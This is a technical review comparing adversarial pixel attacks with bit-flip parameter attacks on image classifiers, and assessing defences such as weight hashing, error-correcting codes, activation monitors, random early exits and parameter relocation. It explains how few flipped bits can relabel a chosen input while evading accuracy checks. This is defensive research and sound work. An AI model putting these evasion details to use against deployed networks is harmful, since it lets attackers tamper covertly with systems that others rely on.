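| | Pixel attack | Parameter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The altered input only | Potentially every input |
| Persistence | The network never changes | Lasts until someone restores or retrains the parameters |
| Access | Control of the input, sometimes with knowledge of the network | Ability to change the parameters, usually with knowledge of their values |
| Variables | 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image | About 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18 |
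| What an observer can see | An altered input and an ordinary network | An ordinary input and an altered network |
| Each additional input | A separate change | A change that must be compatible with all the earlier ones |

Access to the network is probably the largest practical difference. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan need only the network's outputs for the images they try. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) made their images without querying the network they attacked. They trained a substitute on 100 labelled digits and altered images until the substitute gave the target label, then showed these images to the real network. The real network also gave the target label to 66% of the images when the change was 10% of the largest possible, and to 78% when it was 20%.

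Parameter changes are unlikely to transfer in this way. Two networks trained separately can give the same answers even though the parameters in corresponding positions serve different functions, so a list of changes made for one network would be nearly meaningless in another. Abumandour and colleagues don't need to know the parameter values, but only because they want to ruin the whole network.

However, an attacker who changes parameters doesn't need to control the input when someone uses the network. The original photograph gets the target label no matter who submits it, whereas an attacker who changes pixels has to get the altered version submitted.

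This also affects what a defender can detect. *USAD* (2026) presents statistical tests for altered inputs. Two of them detected sparse pixel attacks in essentially every trial, whether the attacker changed 10 pixels or 100. In the one-input parameter attack, the chosen input is an ordinary image, so such tests should not flag it.

Pixel attacks are simpler for several inputs because each image is a separate problem, so the thousandth attack is no harder than the first. The fault sneaking attack changed more parameters as the number of images grew, and its success levelled off at about ten images. A universal bias change needs no modification for additional inputs, but the attacker can't choose which inputs it affects. Speed is a smaller difference. The single attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* takes about 0.15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while Bai and colleagues report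 113 seconds for their integer programming. The hardware and goals differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

### Does a larger number of variables make the attack harder?

Zhao and colleagues say that changing parameters is harder than changing pixels because a parameter change affects every input and because a network usually has far more parameters than an image has pixels. The first reason describes a real difficulty and is much stronger than the second.

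Extra variables, like the extra layers in Evans and Tanner's proof, never increase the size of the smallest successful change, and they usually reduce it. By the linear approximation, a signed step lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes, and every additional parameter with a nonzero gradient adds to this sum. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same argument about pixels to explain why images with many pixels are so easy to attack.

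Extra parameters also help the attacker preserve the labels of other inputs. Each of these labels restricts which changes are possible, and a layer with more parameters can satisfy more of these restrictions. In a network with only a handful of parameters, it would often be impossible to relabel one image without changing the labels of the others.

An exhaustive search for the fewest changes takes longer when there are more variables, but an attack doesn't have to search the whole network. Bai and colleagues search only the last-layer weights of two classes, which have 8,192 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18. A pixel attack on the photograph being classified would have far more variables, because the photograph has 150,528 colour values, or about 1.2 million bits. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes much less computation than the pixel attacks they compare it with, although it has more variables.

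A better theoretical reason to call parameter attacks difficult, from Wurm's hardness proof, is that parameters in different layers are multiplied together. An attacker who changes only one layer avoids this problem.

Wen and colleagues also say that perturbing all the parameters is unlikely to scale because there are so many. They would have to store a separate perturbation for every task, but an attacker who wants one wrong label needs only one change, and it can be sparse.

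### Comparing the sizes of the changes

The changes of 0.38 per pixel and 0.217 per parameter can't be compared directly because they have different units. Pixels have a fixed range from black to white, but parameters have no such scale, because rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can change their values without changing the network's outputs. The size of a successful parameter change can therefore depend heavily on how the weights are scaled.

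Counting changes isn't enough to compare the two attacks. A colour pixel has three values of eight bits each, so changing five pixels can alter up to 120 bits, which is far more than flipping seven bits in a network's parameters. Pixel attackers also limit the number of changes so that people won't notice them, whereas parameter attackers do so to rewrite as little memory as possible.

The margin m is the same quantity in both attacks, so it is a fairer starting point for comparing them. In both, m/‖g‖ estimates the length of the shortest change that closes the margin, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels or the parameters. Dividing this estimate by the norm of the image or of the weights gives a relative size without units. Evans and Tanner describe their bound on parameter changes as a direct analogue of the classical results for inputs.

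For a fully connected first layer, relative sizes allow an exact comparison. The weight change that reproduces a pixel change d has length ‖W₁d‖/‖x‖. If ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector, then ‖W₁d‖ is at most ‖W₁‖‖d‖, and so

‖ΔW‖/‖W₁‖ ≤ ‖d‖/‖x‖.

If changing an image by 5% of its length gives it the target label, then changing the first-layer weights by at most 5% of their size does the same. In the fifteen-parameter classifier, the signed pixel change is 54% of the image's length, and the shortest weight change with the same effect on the margin is at most 49% of the weights' size. Measured by relative size, changing one label through the parameters is never harder than changing it through the pixels, if the labels of other inputs don't matter. The relative size of the weight change depends on how the network scales its parameters, but under every scaling it is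 at most the relative size of the pixel change.

Success rates and harm to other inputs can be compared directly if both attacks aim for the same kind of label. Bai and colleagues' parameter attack gave every chosen image its target label on an ImageNet ResNet-18. The best sparse pixel attacks left about 3% of the images correctly labelled on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after changing 50 pixels, but they accepted any wrong label, so these results don't show which attack is stronger. A pixel attack by definition does no harm to other inputs, while even a very good parameter attack does some.

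### Whether protection carries over

The usual protection against pixel attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a digit network's error rate on images altered by the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because of the first-layer equivalence, some of this protection must extend to parameters. If no pixel change up to a certain size alters an image's label, then no first-layer bias change of the form W₁d, where d is within that size, alters it either. This covers only first-layer bias changes of that form, so changes to other layers could still alter the label.

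The inequality above implies that if an image keeps its label under every first-layer weight change of up to 5%, it also keeps its label under every pixel change of up to 5%. This guarantee is broader than the one in the opposite direction, which suggests that protecting parameters should help against pixel attacks more than protecting against pixel attacks helps against parameter changes.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested whether training a network against pixel changes also makes it robust to weight changes, and vice versa, using small networks for handwritten digits. Their attack takes 100 signed steps, each of which can change both pixels and weights, within separate limits. The network trained against pixel changes was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network, while the one trained against weight changes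 was only slightly more robust to pixel changes. That gain may be small because the training covered changes of only 0.01 per weight and penalised an upper limit on the resulting error, which does not guarantee that any label stays the same.

Their analysis suggests why a network can be protected against pixel changes but not against weight changes. A pixel error is multiplied by the first layer's weights, while an error in any layer's weights is multiplied by the activations that reach that layer. Later layers can then enlarge both errors by the same factors. Training against pixel attacks can therefore succeed by reducing the effect of the early weights, without making the activations smaller. When Tsai and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty on the effect of weight changes, the network's overall score across both kinds of attack was about 24% higher than with adversarial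 training alone.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion for convolutional networks. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained small networks to recognize digits, with and without adversarial training, then set more and more of their weights to zero at random. The adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. With 40% at zero, their accuracy averaged 70%, down from 98%. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes to positions that resist pixel attacks but are fragile when weights fail.

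This is weak evidence about deliberate attacks. The 70% is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so the outcome depended heavily on which weights failed. Setting 40% of the weights to zero at random is also very different from changing a few chosen by an attacker. Like the 2021 experiment, this experiment measured overall accuracy, not how easily one chosen input can be given one chosen label.

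Combining the two kinds of training may still be worthwhile. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) recommends disturbing the weights during training to improve robustness on new inputs. Tsai and colleagues had doubts about adversarial training on weights alone, because the attacker and the training would both adjust the same numbers. Training can also make a disturbance of fixed size matter less by making the network's numbers larger. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this when they disturbed hidden activations instead of pixels and the activations became very large.

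The sparse attacks that work best change weights in the last layer. By Evans and Tanner's formula, the shortest weight change there depends on the ratio of the margin to the length of the chosen input's feature vector, so training makes these attacks harder only if it raises that ratio. Adversarial training can make a network resist pixel attacks without raising the ratio, by making the features move less when the pixels change.

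## Preventing and detecting such changes

A defence can force an attacker to alter more parameters than is practical. It can also detect changes to the stored parameters, or limit their effect so that the chosen input keeps its original label. Researchers designed most defences to stop attacks that wreck a network's overall accuracy, and have tested only some of them against attacks that change one input's label.

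### Making the required change larger

Bai and colleagues tested two defences of this kind by attacking 8-bit ResNets that used them. One defence, piece-wise clustering, adds a training penalty that pushes weights away from zero. The other doubles the width of the network. The table gives each network's accuracy before any attack and the average number of bit flips needed to relabel one image.

| Network | Accuracy | GDA | Integer programming |
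|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.16% | 26.83 | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-10, clustered | 91.01% | 52.76 | 18.93 |
| CIFAR-10, double width | 94.29% | 48.96 | 8.79 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 69.50% | 18.54 | 7.37 |
| ImageNet, clustered | 63.62% | 107.59 | 51.11 |
| ImageNet, double width | 71.35% | 20.01 | 8.48 |

Both methods still gave every chosen image its target label in the defended networks, so the defences made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

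Clustering probably works by reducing the relative effect of each bit flip. If most weights are near zero, flipping a top bit changes a weight by many times the size of a typical weight. Clustering brings typical weights closer in size to the largest one, so a single flip has less effect relative to the rest of the logit.

The figure of 51.11 flips probably overstates the protection. On the clustered ImageNet network, Bai and colleagues started the search with a limit of 50 flips instead of the usual 5, and the results stayed close to 50, so many of those attacks might have succeeded with fewer flips. The defence does have an effect, though, because GDA has no such limit and its flip count rose almost sixfold.

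The defense also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was 5.88 percentage points, or about 2,900 more errors on the 50,000 validation images, while the integer-programming attack on the undefended network caused only about 45. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 1.15 points.

Doubling the width improved accuracy but roughly quadrupled the number of weights in most layers. On ImageNet it added only one or two flips, so width alone probably does not explain the VGG-16's high flip counts.

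Some defences against general damage to a network can make the one-input attack easier. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two training methods that restrict weights to −1 or +1, which greatly increases the number of bit flips needed to cause general damage. With at most 50 flips, the integer-programming attack relabelled between 52% and 81% of chosen images on ordinary VGG-16 networks, depending on the dataset, and at least 90% on the binarised versions.

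### Proving that a few flips are not enough

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) applies formal verification to the question of how many bit flips a given network can withstand. This means proving that no permitted flip has the unwanted effect, instead of trying out attacks.

For the last layer's weights, such a proof takes only simple arithmetic, because the effects of separate flips add up. The owner sums the k largest reductions in the margin that single flips could cause. If the total is smaller than the margin, no k flips in those weights can produce the target label. In the earlier example, with features (4, 2, 1, 0) and a step size of 0.005, one flip can reduce the margin by at most 128 × 0.005 × 4 = 2.56. If the margin were 3, no single flip in those weights could change the label to the target, but two might.

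Flips in earlier layers are harder to analyse because their effects pass through nonlinear functions. A verifier can calculate a range that must contain each unit's activation after any permitted flip, then carry these ranges forward to the logits. If the source logit's lower bound is above every other logit's upper bound, no permitted flip can change the label. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges also include combinations of values that no actual flip produces. An exact search can then determine whether a permitted flip changes the label, but it takes longer.

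A proof that bit flips cannot change a label applies only to the inputs, parameters and number of flips it covers, and the model's owner does not know which input an attacker will choose. An attack using integer programming relabelled all 1,000 chosen ImageNet images on an 8-bit ResNet-18, so a proof for any of those images can only cover fewer flips than the attack used.

### Why clean accuracy is a poor detector

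Measuring a network's accuracy again may not reveal such a change. The integer-programming attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, whereas chance alone would typically move a measurement on 50,000 new images by about 0.2 points. The chosen input is unlikely to be among the test images, and even if it were, it would add only one error.

A better test is to run the same images through the network before and after the change and compare the labels one by one. A 0.09-point fall in accuracy means at least 0.09% of labels changed. If that rate holds for the owner's own images, a set of 1,000 has about a 59% chance of containing at least one changed label, and a set of 5,000 has about a 99% chance. Comparing the logits is more sensitive, because they can shift without changing any label.

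All of these tests detect an attack by its side effects, and a more precise attack has fewer. When Tyukin and colleagues' stealth attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, it had no effect on any image in the secret test set, so none of these tests would have detected it.

An integrity check compares the network's parameters with a record made when the network was known to be sound. Every parameter attack changes at least one stored number, so the owner can detect it without guessing which input it targets or waiting for a wrong answer.

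### A hash of the parameters

HASHTAG, a detector by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, uses a hash function to calculate an 8-bit signature from the parameters of each layer it checks. The signature almost always changes if the parameters do, so the detector recalculates it while the network is in use and compares it with the original. Storing signatures takes less space than keeping a second copy of every parameter, which would double the storage. If a signature does not match, the detector raises an alarm and the owner reloads the original parameters.

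The calculation uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It takes the layer's 8-bit weights x₁, x₂ and so on in a secret order, and updates a running value h:

hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If one weight changes, the running value changes at that point. The remaining weights are the same in the original and altered calculations, and neither the exclusive or nor the table turns two different values into the same one, so the final signatures differ. The detector therefore always catches a change to a single weight in a layer it checks.

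If two or more weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one's effect on the hash. This happens for only one of the 256 possible values of the last changed weight, so the chance of missing the attack is about 1 in 256, or 0.4%. In simulations with lists of 1,000 numbers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar found the same rate whether 2 or 16 of the numbers changed. Hashing a second time with a different table would reduce the chance to about 1 in 65,000.

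HASHTAG saves time by checking only the layers most likely to come under attack. It estimates how much the average loss ℓ would change if a parameter θ reversed its sign. To first order this is 2θ · ∂ℓ/∂θ, so one backward pass gives the estimate for every parameter. A parameter's sensitivity is the square of its estimate, up to a constant factor, and a layer's score is the average of its five highest sensitivities. Five is roughly the most flips that the progressive bit search made in any one layer.

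Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran that attack, which wrecks overall accuracy, 50 times on each of six networks. Checking one layer was enough to detect every attack on an AlexNet and a VGG-11. Detecting every attack took two layers for two of the ResNets, three for a ResNet-34 and five for a MobileNetV2. There were no false alarms, because unaltered weights always give the same signature. The check took at most 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the network took to run on a small graphics processor.

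They did not test one-input changes, but argue that a signature reveals a change whatever its purpose. This is true of the layers the detector checks. But the ranking is based on the average loss, while the one-input methods that need the fewest flips change the last layer. An owner concerned about such attacks should include that layer or check them all. Checking all 21 layers of a ResNet-18, with a separate table for each, would need about 5.4 kilobytes of storage, though hashing every weight would take longer.

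Wang and colleagues object that integrity checks need a trusted program running alongside the network at all times, which some devices cannot provide. The checks also do not show what the right answer would have been, so after an alarm the owner has to withhold answers or reload the network.

### Codes that repair the stored file

Error-correcting codes can repair some changes as well as detect them. They store extra bits calculated from the data, which can be used to recover the original data when only a few bits are wrong. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) uses such a code in a defence called PARDEF. It rounds the weights to eight bits and stores them in blocks, with one extra bit for every seven bits of data. When the network loads, a decoder repairs the blocks it can, and it should refuse to load the network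 if it finds errors it cannot repair.

After an attack with 50 flips, the decoder repaired 64–70% of the damaged blocks and detected errors it could not repair in another 29–36%. It decoded at most 0.6% to wrong values without detecting an error. As with the hash, this result should depend little on the purpose of the flips, so the code looks promising against one-input changes to a stored file.

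PARDEF has two other parts. Before the network is stored, PARDEF uses a secret key to reorder and rescale its channels without changing any of its answers. This makes it harder to match the stored parameters to the original ones. While the network is running, PARDEF adds slight random noise to the parameters and averages five passes for each input. If the two most probable labels are close, it makes 25 passes and takes a vote.

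Duan and colleagues tested the whole system only against general damage, counting an attack as successful on an image if the network labelled it correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. When the attacker knew about the defence and made 50 flips, the success rate was 34–41%, compared with 71–85% without the defence. Attacks designed to counter several parts of the defence at once succeeded 42–50% of the time. These rates seem too high for a system that refuses to load a file with detected errors, so the researchers probably continued testing with partly repaired networks. Refusing to load the file would prevent the wrong answers but take the service offline.

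The code protects parameters only until they are loaded. The attack succeeded on 44–49% of images with 75 flips in the stored file, and on 68–75% with the same number of flips in memory after loading. The vote can still run after loading, but it runs only when the network is uncertain, and nobody has tested it against an attack that gives one input a confident wrong label.

PARDEF lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points on ResNet-32 and VGG-16, and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on two vision transformers. The typical time per answer rose by up to about 7%, or to roughly four times the original if every input went to a vote. Files shrank by about 70% because the originals used 32 bits per parameter. The strongest version requires a protected area of the processor to keep the key secret.

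### Monitoring activations

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the effects of a change instead of checking the parameters. Counters added to the chip that runs the network record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations near zero and the spread of the values. A small classifier compares these with records from the unaltered network and raises an alarm if they look abnormal. The system then finds the layers that have shifted most and resets any weight in them that is unusually far from the layer's average.

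All the tests concern general damage. The system detected 91.3% of cases with a single random flip and 97.4% with eight, with false alarm rates of 4.2% and 2.9%. If the 4.2% rate applied to every query, a service answering 10,000 queries would raise about 420 false alarms. For 32-bit parameters, the system detected 95–98% of flips in the exponent but only 70–75% of flips in the mantissa, which change a parameter less.

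Repair worked well on most image networks. In one ResNet-18, 15 flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and repair restored it to 67.4%. Another ResNet-18 fell from 93.1% to 29.3% after 100 flips that reversed the signs of large weights, and repair raised it only to 46.9%. The language model Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% and recovered only to 27%.

These results provide little evidence about one-input changes. If only last-layer weights change, the activations in every earlier layer stay the same, so only the statistics of the logits can shift. The repair step may not help either, because a flipped 8-bit weight need not be an outlier. For example, flipping the top bit of 85 gives −43, which is closer to zero.

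Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor uses less than 3% more energy and less than 4% more chip area, and makes each answer about 10% slower. With only 20 counters, the delay falls to about 6% and the detection rate is 93.6%. This overhead does not depend on how many bits the attacker flips, whereas an error-correcting code needs more extra bits the more errors it must repair. The overhead figures come from a circuit design and scaled estimates for existing chips. The detection rates come from a larger classifier running in software, so they may not hold for the small one on the chip.

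### Answering from a random exit

Even an undetected change can only affect inputs that pass through the altered parameters. Aegis, a defence that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, uses this by adding small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers without altering the original parameters. For each query, it randomly selects three to five exits and returns the answer of the first one that is confident enough. A change to the last layer doesn't affect inputs that leave at an earlier exit.

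Changes in earlier layers can still affect the exits after them. To prepare the exits for this, Wang and colleagues flip the bits with the largest gradients in a copy of the network, then train the exits on both the resulting activations and ordinary ones.

Aegis was tested against the integer-programming attack on one input, with at most 50 bit flips. The table gives the success rates, and its last column is for an attacker who knew about the exits and targeted them too.

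| Network and images | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-32, STL-10 | 100% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-32, Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 0.3% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 56.4% | 4.4% | 44.8% |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 81.4% | 2.0% | 26.8% |
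| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 51.8% | 17.3% | 15.0% |

Choosing exits at random matters most against the informed attacker. With fixed exits, the informed attack succeeded at least 78% of the time on every network. But Aegis protects much less well in some tests than in others. On Tiny-ImageNet, the informed attack did worse than the ordinary one. An informed attacker could use either, so the true risk there is at least the higher of the two success rates. Bai and colleagues also succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 with far fewer than 50 bit flips, so a stronger attack than the one used in these tests may be possible.

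Wang and colleagues report that the defense lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points, but Duan and colleagues measured losses of 4.7 to 17.2 points when they ran the published code. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the reported losses are 1.26 and 17.20 points, although the unprotected networks had almost the same accuracy. Duan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Adding the exits also increased the size of that network from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, but answering early roughly halved the average time per query.

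### Moving the parameters

An attacker who flips bits by their position in memory needs to know where each parameter is. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) adds units whose weights and biases are all zero and layers that pass on their input unchanged. These additions don't affect the network's answers, but they shift the parameters stored after them. The software picks a random arrangement, checks that no sensitive bit now occupies a position that held one before, and tries again if one does. It can repeat this every few minutes, so an old list of positions soon becomes useless.

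The planned bit flips still happen, but they change other parameters. In an 8-bit network, these misplaced flips usually do little harm, though this is less certain if they change the high-precision biases that Abumandour and colleagues studied.

Yan and colleagues tested the defence against the same one-input attack, which used between 9 and 19 bit flips on average. The attack always succeeded on five unprotected networks. With the defence, it succeeded on 1.5 to 2.7% of images for four of the networks and on none for the fifth, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When the attacker also flipped bits around each planned position, the success rate stayed below 3%. The defence changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points and increased a ResNet-20's running time by 6.6%.

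Yan and colleagues list an attack success rate of 1.9% against their defence and 6.3% against Aegis on a ResNet-32. The two figures come from different tests. They took the second from the Aegis paper, where the undefended network had an accuracy of 92.79%, compared with 84.38% for their own. The two groups also assume different attackers. For Aegis, Wang and colleagues let the attacker know everything except the random choice of exits, whereas Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the rearranged network. The results from Yan and colleagues therefore apply to someone disturbing memory from outside, not to an insider who can read and rewrite the file in use.
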